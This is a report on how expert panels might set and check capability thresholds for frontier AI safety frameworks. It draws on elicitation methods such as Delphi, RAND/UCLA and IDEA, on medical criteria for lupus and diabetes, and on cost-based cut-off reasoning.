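The least popular of the survey's 98 statements was that thresholds should be left to AI companies alone. One of the most popular was that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54). Respondents still supported input from AI companies (1.12), almost as strongly as from intergovernmental organisations (1.19), though less than from academic institutions (1.43) or civil society (1.28). Support for consulting the general public was weaker (0.66), and some respondents worried that the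 public lacked the technical knowledge to contribute.

Agreement was also strong on who should check whether a model has crossed a threshold. Accredited outside assessors scored 1.28, state bodies 0.89 and the companies 0.79. When the statement also allowed unaccredited auditors, support fell to 0.46 and opinions varied more than on almost any other statement.

Respondents from business agreed less than others that a company should notify an independent public body when its model crosses a capability threshold (0.50 against 1.33). They were slightly against deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds (−0.08), which others supported (0.70). They were also less concerned about the limitations of current model tests (0.67 against 1.46). Only about 25 respondents said they worked in business, so the size of these gaps is uncertain.

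The experts clearly preferred mixed panels, but it is easy to agree with a statement that gives every group a seat. The survey had no questions about how many seats each group should have, who would choose the members or whether company staff should vote. Academics' input scored highest, but academics were also the largest group of respondents. The experts answered in autumn 2024, so the survey cannot show how the much more capable models of 2026 have affected their views.

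### Who could convene a panel

Standards bodies have the most experience of getting rival companies, academics and officials to agree on a text. In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, Pistillo (2025) proposes that these bodies break each dangerous capability into "precursory capabilities", smaller skills without which the dangerous one is impossible. An assessor could then test for those skills instead of interpreting a phrase such as "meaningfully improved assistance". Companies would refer to the shared list in their own frameworks. Pistillo suggests international bodies such as ISO and IEC, or national and regional ones such as NIST in the United States, BSI in Britain, and CEN and CENELEC in Europe.

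This route is slow, since an ISO standard commonly takes about three years. Pistillo therefore proposes starting with the Frontier Model Forum, where developers would reach a preliminary consensus for a standards body to take further with a wider group. This would save time and bring in the people who know the tests best. It would also let the companies write the first draft, and later participants might find it easier to adjust that draft than to question which capabilities it had left out.

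A standards body can work faster when it does not have to produce a formal standard. China's National Technical Committee 260, which sets cybersecurity standards, published versions of its AI safety framework in 2024, 2025 and September 2026. For the latest, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the committee brought together specialist institutions, research institutes and companies under the guidance of the national internet regulator. An appendix sets out principles for grading AI risks.

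Government institutes can contribute testing experience to a panel, and they do not sell models. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested frontier models for three years. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes a plan to develop best practice with companies, which could later inform formal standards. The institute could host a panel under this plan, but it does not seek to impose requirements, so companies could ignore the result.

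*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal published in November, would give the task to the US government. NIST, the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence, national security and health agencies would write a common hazard scale covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with required safeguards for each level. The agencies would test the scale against real incidents and publish it within six months. Federal examiners stationed inside AI companies would check that each model's safeguards matched its level.

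This group could discuss classified hazards, and its examiners would have full access to models. The proposal takes its scale from the Department of Energy's nuclear hazard categories and the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle pathogens. Those comparisons are less useful for setting the cut-offs. Nuclear hazard categories depend largely on how much radioactive material a site holds, which inspectors can measure, and biosafety experts can draw on a record of infections. An agency has no comparable quantity to measure for how dangerous a model is, so six months would leave little time to settle the judgments involved.

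Government agencies have interests as well. The proposal notes that the Pentagon spent nearly $200 million in 2025 to bring commercial AI into military and intelligence work, so one prospective author of the scale is also a customer for commercial AI. Governments also change their policies. In 2025, Washington revoked an order that had required developers to report models trained above a set amount of computing power (Bello, 2026, *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI They Cannot Access*).

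An international body would depend less on any one government. According to Bello, signatories from 29 countries and the European Commission have backed a Finnish and Norwegian call for an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Bello objects that states cannot act together on a threshold they have not defined together. Such an institution would therefore need a definition panel before it could convene states.

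### The White House accord

The current American effort relies on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of leading technology companies agreed to an accord that included independent audits, and Trump planned a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the administration's task force adopted its charter in October.

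On 3 December the task force met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). They set dates for four central goals of what *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) calls a "nonbinding accord". The companies are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. They also promised a roadmap of technical controls for areas including cybersecurity and biosecurity by the end of the year, according to a Chinese news brief, *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (CFi.CN, 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by the end of January 2027. Reviews by company boards are also due in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

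In early December there was therefore still only a deadline for the minimum standards. They concern a company's internal controls, such as who must approve a release and what records staff must keep. A company could meet them while using a capability threshold that its competitors would interpret differently. An outside auditor could confirm that the company had followed its own procedure, but would have no common definition for judging the company's verdict on a model.

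## Collecting and combining the panel's judgments

If a panel talks until everyone agrees, the result may be the view of its most senior or most persistent member. Expert elicitation procedures are designed to prevent this. Each expert records a judgment in private, learns what the others think, and can then revise their own judgment. The table compares three of these procedures.

| Procedure | What each expert gives | Contact between rounds | Result |
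|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi method | Ratings or estimates, with reasons | Anonymous written feedback | The group's answers and how closely they agree |
| RAND/UCLA appropriateness method | A rating from 1 to 9 for each scenario | A meeting with a moderator | A verdict on each scenario |
| IDEA protocol | A range, a best guess and a confidence level | A discussion with a facilitator | A combined estimate with a range |

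### The Delphi method

RAND, an American research organisation, developed the Delphi method in the late 1940s and early 1950s. A coordinator sends every expert the same questions, and the experts answer alone and give their reasons. The coordinator then sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons, and the experts can change their answers. Two or three rounds are common.

Anonymity in a Delphi study makes it easier for a junior researcher to contradict a famous professor, and for the professor to back down. The experts' written reasons can also spread knowledge that only one of them had. Because nobody has to travel, the study can include hundreds of people.

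The method works less well when the questions are unclear. Experts who never meet may all answer yes to "Would this model significantly help a novice?" while picturing different novices. Panelists also drop out between rounds. If those with minority views leave first, the answers move closer together even though nobody has changed their mind.

There is no standard rule for what counts as consensus, and RAND describes the available guidance on the method as thin. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used a five-point scale for some questions in their Delphi study of AI risks, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They counted a consensus only if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median (the middle answer) and more than 60% matched it exactly.

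Suppose 100 experts answer, with 55 choosing 4 and the other 45 choosing 3 or 5. The median is 4, but there is no consensus under this rule because only 55% chose the median. Under a looser rule that required 90% to be within one point of the median, the same answers would count as consensus. A coordinator who chooses the rule after seeing the answers can therefore decide whether the panel reached consensus.

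### The RAND/UCLA appropriateness method

Doctors often have to treat patients unlike those in any clinical trial. In the mid-1980s, researchers at RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles developed a way for panels to judge such cases. *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001) describes the steps.

A research team reviews the evidence on a treatment and writes scenarios in which it might be used, sometimes more than a thousand of them. One might describe a patient with severe chest pain despite medication, two diseased heart arteries and a low to moderate risk from surgery. Panel members work at home, without conferring, and rate the treatment for each scenario from 1 (the expected harms greatly outweigh the benefits) to 9 (the benefits greatly outweigh the harms).

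The panel then meets for a day or two. Each member receives a sheet showing the group's ratings of each scenario alongside their own. The moderator focuses on scenarios that split the panel, and the discussion may reveal that members were picturing different patients. One panel on heart treatment decided to separate patients with a negative stress test from those with an inconclusive one, because members thought differently about the two groups. An AI panel might similarly divide people with a "basic technical background" into those with and without laboratory experience. Members then rate the scenarios again in private, and the moderator does not push them to agree.

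These final ratings determine the verdict. The usual rules for a panel of nine are:

- **Agreement:** no more than two members rate outside the band (1–3, 4–6 or 7–9) that contains the median.
- **Disagreement:** at least three members rate in the 1–3 band and at least three in the 7–9 band.
- **Verdict:** the treatment is appropriate if the median is 7–9, uncertain if it is 4–6 and inappropriate if it is 1–3. Disagreement makes the verdict uncertain whatever the median.

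The table applies these rules to three invented scenarios.

| Scenario | Nine ratings, in order | Median | Agreement or disagreement | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 8, 9 | 8 | Agreement | Appropriate |
| B | 2, 3, 3, 7, 8, 8, 9, 9, 9 | 8 | Disagreement | Uncertain |
| C | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9, 9 | 8 | Neither | Appropriate |

All three scenarios have a median of 8, but only A counts as agreement. In B, three members think the treatment would do more harm than good, so the verdict is "uncertain". In C, three members rate below the 7–9 band, which is too many for agreement, but none rates low enough for disagreement. The verdict is still "appropriate", so readers cannot assume from the verdict that the panel agreed. Fitch and colleagues note that researchers rarely use the agreement rule.

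One panel member can change the verdict. If a member raised a rating from 3 to 4 in scenario B, only two ratings would remain in the lowest band and the verdict would switch to "appropriate". Real panels have similar borderline cases. A Spanish panel on heart procedures met again in 1996 to consider 90 possible inconsistencies among about 2,000 scenarios. In most of the 90, a small change by one or two members would have changed the verdict.

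Researchers at the Carlos III Health Institute in Madrid developed a measure of disagreement that depends less on the boundaries between bands. It uses the spread between the 30th and 70th percentiles of the ratings. The panel disagrees if this spread is larger than

limit = 2.35 + 1.5 × d

where d is the distance from the midpoint of the spread to 5, the middle of the scale. In scenario B, the two percentiles are 4.6 and 8.6, so the spread is 4.0 and its midpoint is 6.6. The limit is 2.35 + 1.5 × 1.6 = 4.75. Since the spread is below the limit, scenario B no longer counts as disagreement and the verdict becomes "appropriate".

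The Madrid measure allows more spread when most ratings lean towards one end of the scale. That may be reasonable for a routine medical decision, but a panel judging a dangerous capability might prefer the older rule, under which a high median would not hide three strong objections out of nine.

Another weakness of the scale is that a member may choose 5 because the treatment seems to do as much good as harm, or because they feel unable to judge it. An AI panel would need to know which, because a member who cannot judge may only need more test results.

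### The IDEA protocol

IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Experts using this protocol estimate quantities or probabilities. For quantities, Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, recommend four questions. If the quantity is how many of 100 biology graduates would complete a laboratory task with a model's help, a coordinator would ask:

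1. What is the lowest plausible number?
2. What is the highest plausible number?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you that the true number lies within your range?

An expert might give a lowest value of 10, a highest value of 40, a best guess of 20, and 80% confidence that the true value lies between the lowest and highest. Over many questions answered with 80% confidence, about eight in ten of that expert's ranges should contain the true value. Asking for the extremes first keeps the expert from fixing on a best guess and building a narrow range around it.

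The experts then see one another's answers and discuss them with a facilitator. They clarify ambiguous wording and compare evidence, but do not try to agree. Each makes a new private estimate, and the coordinator combines the estimates mathematically.

*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) tested the protocol on events that could later be measured. The researchers randomly divided 76 people into eight groups and asked them to predict 14 quantities on Australia's Great Barrier Reef, such as sea temperature and the density of a coral-eating starfish. The combined estimates were almost always better than individual ones, and discussion followed by a second round of estimates improved them further.

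How a coordinator combines estimates matters most when experts disagree widely. If three experts expect a model to cause 100, 200 and 9,000 extra attacks a year, the mean is 3,100 and the median is 200. The highest estimate accounts for almost all of the mean, but the median would be the same if that estimate were 300.

IDEA also cannot settle questions of value, such as how much help from a model counts as "significant". The procedure is demanding enough that Hemming and colleagues recommend no more than 15 to 20 questions in a day of face-to-face work.

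### Learning and conformity

When experts' answers move closer together between rounds, the experts may have learned something or may have followed the majority. The final answers can look the same either way. In the reef study, the researchers could compare the estimates with measurements, and the estimates improved in the second round, which shows that at least some of the movement was learning.

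Some panels try to limit peer pressure. Participants in *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, which used IDEA to identify emerging issues in biology, scored issues anonymously in both rounds and did not seek consensus. Anonymity helps, but experts who can see the group's answers still know when they are in the minority. A panel that cannot check its judgments against outcomes could measure this influence by showing half its members the group's answers and reasons, and the other half only the reasons. If answers converged much more in the first half than in the second, conformity would be a likely cause.

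### Whether a second panel would agree

A panel's verdicts are less useful if another group of equally qualified experts would have reached different ones. Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998), in *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse*, tested this for the RAND/UCLA method. They studied coronary revascularization, which restores blood flow to the heart, and hysterectomy, the removal of the womb. For each procedure, they randomly assembled three nine-member panels from experts nominated by medical societies, balancing the specialties. The three panels independently rated the same scenarios.

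The table shows how often pairs of panels agreed, and the kappa for all three panels together.

| Question | Agreement between pairs of panels | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Is coronary revascularization inappropriate? | 95%, 94%, 96% | 0.52 |
| Is coronary revascularization necessary? | 93%, 92%, 92% | 0.83 |
| Is hysterectomy inappropriate? | 88%, 70%, 74% | 0.51 |

Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. It can be modest even when two panels agree on 95% of scenarios, because panels that call few scenarios inappropriate would agree on most scenarios by chance. Two panels that each called a random 5% of scenarios inappropriate would agree on about 90% of all scenarios.

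When Shekelle and colleagues applied each panel's criteria to patients who had undergone the procedures, the share of cases classed as inappropriate varied by 100%, meaning it could double depending on the panel, and the share classed as necessary varied by 20%. They concluded that the criteria could help compare groups of patients but should not be used alone to direct an individual's care. A frontier safety framework uses a threshold to make a decision about one model, which is like using the criteria to direct one patient's care.

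Panels may agree more when they have better evidence. Fitch and colleagues suggest this as a likely explanation for the stronger results on heart treatment, but say it needs further study. If they are right, AI panels should expect more disagreement, since direct evidence on catastrophic misuse is scarce. A panel's membership also affects its judgments, since doctors who perform a procedure consistently rate it more favourably than doctors who do not.

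The method has had some success when evidence was scarce. In 1984, a panel rated surgery to clear the main arteries in the neck when only one randomised trial existed. Over the next 14 years, six more trials confirmed the panel's ratings for 44 scenarios and contradicted none. Those scenarios covered about 30% of the operations that surgeons performed, so the trials did not test most of the panel's practical advice.

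### What AI panels have produced

Three recent projects used structured elicitation to study AI risks, but none produced a capability threshold. One mainly ranked risks, and the other two made forecasts that could help a panel set a threshold.

Saeri and colleagues ran a three-round Delphi study from September to November 2025. It included 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed every round. For each of 24 risks within their expertise, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They did this for two scenarios for the next five years, one in which current practices continued and one in which governments and organisations took practical, cost-effective precautions. Between rounds, they saw anonymous comments and charts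 of the group's answers.

The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm for four of the highest-ranked risks.

| Risk | Current practices | Practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Participants gave 18 of the 24 risks an average probability of at least 10% under current practices. With precautions, five remained above 10% and all 24 were at least 5%. Participants judged AI users and the public most vulnerable, and developers of general-purpose AI and governing bodies most responsible for reducing the risks.

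These figures help show which risks need attention, but participants did not say how capable a model must be before a developer has to act. Saeri and colleagues describe the 10% level as a reference point for comparing risks, not an objective threshold. The probabilities may also be too high. Some participants volunteered, and people who worry about AI may have been more likely to do so. Domain experts also tend to give extreme events higher probabilities than people with strong forecasting records.

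Experts may also give different probabilities because they interpret the definition of catastrophic harm differently. Anterola and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime already costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a wide margin of error. If AI caused a fifth of that, losses would reach $100 billion without any single disaster. An expert who added up ordinary crimes could therefore give a much higher probability than one who imagined a single attack.

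In the study, participants reached consensus 81% of the time when the median rating of a group's vulnerability was "extremely vulnerable", but only 14% of the time when it was "moderately vulnerable". Some high ratings may have clustered because the scale went no higher. Even so, a similar pattern would make it hard for panels to set cut-offs, because the difficult cases are usually in the middle.

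Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, used the IDEA protocol to estimate AI's effect on ransomware, software that criminals use to lock or steal a victim's data and demand payment. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached took part. For attacks on small businesses, the experts estimated how many attackers there would be, how often each would try, how likely each step was to succeed and how much damage would follow. They repeated the estimates for AI models able to solve benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty. Between the two rounds of estimates, people with strong forecasting records led an online discussion.

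The experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Murray and colleagues note that this may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%. Modest differences in probability can still have a large effect, because an attack fails if any required step fails. If each of five steps has a 60% chance of success, the whole attack has a 7.8% chance. If each has a 70% chance, the whole attack has a 16.8% chance.

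Some answers also suggested mistakes. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline without AI, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for every level of task difficulty. In the combined results for total harm, the mean was above the range containing the middle half of outcomes because a few very high values raised it substantially. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

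Their approach could still help a panel set a threshold. The panel could first decide how much added harm is unacceptable, then look for the benchmark result at which the experts expect that much harm. Anterola and colleagues say that estimates from the IDEA protocol should eventually replace the illustrative values in their own cyber model.

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute. The organisers first had to define what it would mean for AI progress to become three times faster. Eight AI forecasting experts and ten "superforecasters" (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) then estimated the chance that this would happen.

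The measure of progress was "effective compute", which counts both greater computing power and better methods. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and better methods halve the computing power needed for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. Progress would count as three times faster if, before 2029, effective compute grew as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 through 2023.

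Without this definition, forecasters could have meant very different things. Suppose effective compute had grown tenfold a year, which is a millionfold over six years. Under the organisers' definition, it would have to grow a millionfold in two years, or a thousandfold a year. A forecaster who instead tripled the yearly growth factor would expect only thirtyfold growth a year.

The experts gave a median probability of 20% and the superforecasters 8%. When the organisers asked them to assume that AI systems outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the medians rose to 20.5% and 18%. A definition panel could use this result, because it suggests that tests of month-long projects would be more informative to forecasters than tests of shorter tasks. But there were only 18 participants, so replacing a few of them could have changed the medians considerably.

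The definition still left some ambiguity. It relies on an imaginary panel to judge when two models perform equally well, based on their economic value. The experts generally took threefold acceleration to mean that AI would match people across a wide range of work, while the superforecasters were divided. The groups also disagreed about the consequences. For each of four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID-19, the experts' median probability was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. A gap remained even when forecasters assumed a threefold acceleration.

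## From judgments to criteria and cut-offs

Expert elicitation produces ratings and estimates. To turn them into an operational definition, a panel also has to choose the criteria, weight them and set a cut-off. The panel that wrote the 2019 European and American criteria for lupus documented each step.

In lupus, the immune system attacks the body's own tissues. The disease can affect the skin, joints, kidneys, blood or brain, so two patients may have few symptoms in common. Researchers use the criteria to choose patients for studies, but doctors are not supposed to use them to diagnose lupus or refuse treatment.

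The 1997 criteria for classifying systemic lupus erythematosus had a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 93%, while the 2012 criteria had 97% and 84%. In *2019 EULAR/ACR Classification Criteria for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus*, Aringer, Costenbader and colleagues (2019) aimed to combine the sensitivity of the 2012 criteria with the specificity of the 1997 criteria.

### Choosing and weighting the lupus criteria

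The work began with a Delphi study in which 147 specialists suggested 145 possible criteria. In two further rounds they rated each one from 1 to 9, and the organisers kept the 40 with a median rating of at least 6.5. The organisers also surveyed 339 patients about their early symptoms and collected data on 616 people recently referred by their doctors for possible lupus. The survey and the referral data added fever, fatigue and joint pain, bringing the total to 43.

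A common symptom can still be a poor criterion. In the survey, 89% of lupus patients remembered having fatigue early on. But among people referred for possible lupus, fatigue was less common in those who had the disease (28%) than in those who had something else (37%). Fever was more common in those with lupus (35% against 14%). The final criteria include fever but leave out fatigue. Similarly, a test that every dangerous AI model passes would be a poor criterion if most harmless models pass it too.

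Seven specialists then cut the list to 21 items at a structured meeting. They made one item, a blood test for antinuclear antibodies, an entry requirement. About 98% of lupus patients test positive, so a negative result makes lupus unlikely, but a positive result does little to confirm it. The organisers then reviewed the definitions and split some items, which brought the list to 23 candidates.

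Some of these items tend to occur together. Scoring both hair loss and mouth ulcers, for example, might count one underlying process twice. The organisers therefore sorted the items into ten groups and counted only the highest-scoring item in each.

To set the weights, 17 experts met for a day and a half and made 74 choices between pairs of criteria. In this kind of exercise, experts compare two imaginary patients and say which is more likely to have the disease. Suppose one has had seizures but has normal levels of certain immune proteins, and the other has low levels of those proteins but no seizures. If the experts choose the first patient, seizures must have the higher weight. Software then looks for a set of weights that fits all the choices.

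In *Multicriteria decision analysis process to develop new classification criteria*, Tedeschi, Johnson and colleagues report that the first weights ranked some real cases in an order the experts disagreed with. The experts then repeated the comparisons for arthritis and for skin and mouth symptoms. Repeating comparisons can correct careless choices, but it also moves the weights towards verdicts the experts already favoured.

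The table scores an invented patient who has passed the entry test, using the final weights.

| Finding | Group | Weight | Points counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | General symptoms | 2 | 2 |
| Mouth ulcers | Skin and mouth | 2 | 2 |
| Hair loss | Skin and mouth | 2 | 0 |
| Low white blood cell count | Blood | 3 | 3 |
| Low level of one immune protein | Immune proteins | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | | **10** |

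The cut-off is 10, so this patient just meets the definition. However, the total depends on the assessor's judgment, because a finding counts only if lupus is its most likely explanation. If an infection probably caused the fever, the total falls to 8 and the patient no longer meets the definition.

### Two cut-offs for one score

The experts first set a provisional cut-off using their own judgments of 164 real cases. They ranked 20 by hand, and the software ranked the other 144 by score. The experts then looked for the lowest-ranked case that all of them would call lupus, which gave a cut-off of more than 83 points out of a possible 305.

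Aringer and colleagues then tested that cut-off. Hospitals in 16 countries or territories submitted 2,339 cases, and three specialists who did not know the proposed scores judged whether each patient had lupus. The researchers used 1,001 of these cases to refine the criteria and kept 1,270 for a final test. In the 1,001 cases, a cut-off of 70 gave a better balance than the experts' 83.

| Cut-off | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed per 1,000 people with lupus | False alarms per 1,000 people without it |
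|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 83 (experts) | 81.6% | 98.8% | 184 | 12 |
| 70 or more (data) | 95.4% | 95.2% | 46 | 48 |

The experts' cut-off was strict partly because they had required unanimity, so a single doubter could keep a case below it. An AI panel that required every member to agree before calling a model dangerous would likewise err towards missing dangerous models.

The researchers then raised the weights for joint problems and low white blood cell counts, because the score was missing patients with these findings who clearly had lupus. They also scaled the weights down to small whole numbers, which turned the cut-off of 70 into 10. In the 1,270 cases they had set aside, the final criteria had a sensitivity of 96.1% and a specificity of 93.4%, compared with about 98% and 96% in the cases used for refinement. A small drop is normal when researchers test a score on cases they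 didn't use to tune it.

The final test was easier than ordinary use in two ways. The researchers split one pool of patients at random, so both groups came from the same hospitals. They also excluded 68 patients whose status the three specialists could not agree on, though a definition is most useful for such borderline patients.

Later tests in children, whom the original study barely covered, gave mixed results. *Evaluation of the classification performance and cost-effectiveness of classification criteria in children* found a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 89%. A Chinese study, *Validation and optimization of classification criteria for childhood-onset systemic lupus erythematosus*, found a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 98%, and the best cut-off was again 10.

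All of these studies used specialists' opinions as the reference standard, so they can show that the score reproduces what specialists would conclude but cannot reveal a mistake that most specialists share.

### Tying the cut-off to damage

Diabetes panels had a reference standard that depends less on opinion. High blood glucose damages the small vessels at the back of the eye, and doctors can see this damage, called retinopathy, in photographs. The panels looked for the glucose level at which retinopathy starts to become common. According to *Evaluation for Fasting and 2-hour Glucose and HbA1c for Diagnosing Diabetes*, they used studies of Egyptians, Pima Indians and the general US population.

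The American Diabetes Association's *Diagnosis and Classification of Diabetes* (2025) gives three main cut-offs:

- **Fasting glucose:** 7.0 millimoles per litre (mmol/l)
- **Glucose two hours after a sugary drink:** 11.1 mmol/l
- **A1C, which reflects average glucose over the past two to three months:** 6.5%

A doctor can make the diagnosis from one high result if the patient also has clear symptoms. Otherwise, the doctor needs a second abnormal result, from the same test on another day or from a different test.

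*Glycemic thresholds for diabetes-specific retinopathy* (2011) pooled nine studies with 44,623 participants. Retinopathy was uncommon below a fasting glucose of 6.0 mmol/l and more common above it. The researchers suggested that the fasting cut-off for diabetes could be lowered to 6.5, but the American Diabetes Association still uses 7.0. A person at 6.7 would have diabetes only under the suggested cut-off.

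The data also did not give a single cut-off for every test. For the two-hour test, one statistical method gave a cut-off between 9.8 and 10.6 mmol/l, and another gave 13.0. Kim and Kim's *The Optimal Cutoff Value of Glycated Hemoglobin for Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* found that studies had proposed A1C cut-offs from 5.2% to 7.8%. Eye damage is also an imperfect standard. *The Association of Retinopathy and Plasma Glucose and HbA1c* found that 15% of participants with retinopathy in a Chinese population had normal glucose levels.

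The panels also had to choose which kind of damage to base the cut-off on. David Nathan, who chaired the committee that proposed the A1C cut-off, told Medical Economics that retinopathy was "the complication we can measure most readily". Kim and Kim note that the risks of heart disease and of other small-vessel damage rise steadily with A1C, without a distinct threshold. A panel using heart disease would therefore have had no natural place to put a cut-off.

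### Weighing false alarms against misses

When risk rises steadily, a panel can still choose a cut-off by comparing the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous. If the company adds safeguards, the expected cost of a mistake is (1 − p) × C_false alarm, because the safeguards are wasted only if the model is harmless. If the company does nothing, the expected cost is p × C_miss. Adding safeguards is better when

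p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false alarm

which rearranges to

p > C_false alarm / (C_false alarm + C_miss)

C_miss is the harm that the safeguards would have prevented, minus the burden they would have imposed. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1/51, or about 2%.

Suppose that 100 models each have a 3% chance of being dangerous, and that a false alarm does one unit of harm and a missed dangerous model does 50. Safeguarding all the models would produce about 97 false alarms, or 97 units of harm. Safeguarding none would miss about three dangerous models, or 150 units. If the chance were 1%, safeguarding all would do about 99 units of harm and safeguarding none about 50.

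| Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Add safeguards when the probability of danger exceeds |
|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| 10 times | 9.1% |
| 50 times | 2.0% |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% |

The cost ratio is a value judgment. A virologist can estimate how many people an outbreak would kill, and an economist can estimate what a delayed release would cost, but neither has special authority to say how much delay is worth accepting to make an outbreak less likely. The people who would bear the harm have as much claim to an opinion on that as the experts.

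Panel members who vote directly on a cut-off combine their estimate of the danger with their own view of how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Two members might both put the probability of danger at 5%, but one who considers a miss 50 times as bad as a false alarm would vote for safeguards, while one who considers it ten times as bad would vote against them. An observer might wrongly conclude that they disagree about the evidence. A panel could avoid this by publishing its probability and letting a legislature or regulator decide how many times worse a miss is.

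Statistical methods can hide the same choice. The lupus researchers compared versions of their criteria by adding sensitivity and specificity, which treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad only when half the group has the disease. Among 10,000 patients of whom 100 have lupus, lowering the cut-off from 83 to 70 would find about 14 more cases and add about 356 false alarms. The lower cut-off would be worthwhile only if a miss were at least 26 times as bad as a false alarm. Dangerous models may also be a small minority of those tested, so an AI panel that copied this method could settle how much worse a miss is than a false alarm without noticing.

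The cost rule is hard to apply because experts can rarely estimate the probability of an unprecedented event precisely enough. With a cut-off of 2%, for example, estimates of 1% and 4% lead to opposite decisions. If C_miss includes the end of civilisation, the cut-off may also be so low that no test could show a model to be below it. Applying the rule separately to each safety obligation could make it more useful. A filter on dangerous requests costs much less than a cancelled release, so a company should add the filter at a much lower probability of danger than would justify cancelling the release.

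Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, found that many existing cyber thresholds rely only on capability tests or narrow scenarios and have little connection to evidence about real attacks. They recommend Bayesian networks, which link uncertain factors, such as a model's skill and the strength of defences, and update the overall probability as evidence arrives. Such a network could estimate p, but a person would still have to choose the cost ratio.

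### Turning expected harm into a threshold

Anterola and colleagues use expected harm to compare thresholds that companies word differently. For each type of attack, they calculate yearly harm with and without AI, then add up the differences:

added harm = sum over attack types of (N₁ × P₁ × h₁ − N₀ × P₀ × h₀)

N, P and h again stand for the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm per success, with AI (subscript 1) and without it (subscript 0). In the main calculation, AI increases the number of attempts and, for less elite attackers, the chance of success, while the harm per success stays the same.

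With inputs chosen for a model as capable as Mythos Preview, public release adds an estimated $67.9 billion of cyber harm a year. To cut this harm to $1 billion, a reference point taken from California's SB 53, a company would have to reduce attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what public release allows. An auditor could test such a figure by measuring how often banned customers get through identity checks or users defeat the model's safeguards.

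The dollar figure is much weaker than the method. Anterola and colleagues chose the baseline values for ten types of attack to add up to an external estimate of $500 billion in yearly cybercrime. That estimate could plausibly be as low as $100 billion or as high as $1 trillion, which would put the added harm between about $14 billion and $136 billion. The calculation also leaves out AI's benefits to defenders. If defensive AI prevented three-quarters of the added harm from common crimes such as phishing, about $31 billion would remain.

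All of these totals exceed $1 billion, so the conclusion about public release holds even under large changes to these inputs. But SB 53's figure applies to a single incident, whereas most of the calculated harm comes from many small crimes over a year, so a total above $1 billion doesn't mean that a model is likely to cause a catastrophe as the act defines it.

### Why biology has no number

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues could not fill in the equation at all. There have been almost no sophisticated modern attacks to base an estimate of attempts on, nobody has observed how often a complete attempt succeeds, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. Experts can estimate each term, but they have no record to check their estimates against. The lupus panel did have real cases to check, and only by checking them did it learn that its first cut-off missed 18% of patients.

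Existing tests do not fill the gap. Anterola and colleagues looked for a test that the best models had not already mastered, that more than one organisation had validated, and that covered an attack from planning to release. None met all three conditions.

Most tests measure knowledge and planning, although materials and laboratory skill are bigger obstacles. If one necessary stage has a 1% chance of success, the whole attempt cannot have more than a 1% chance, however much a model improves the other stages. Models already score near the maximum on planning questions, so further gains there may change the overall risk very little. Anterola and colleagues warn that the physical obstacles may not last, because laboratory automation and specialised biological design software are weakening them.

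Trials that cover more of the process are harder to interpret. In Anthropic's trials, participants using Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it, and participants using Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high, just under the company's warning level of 2. Testers then judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful. The trials were small and Anthropic gave no margins of error, so the differences could be due to chance.

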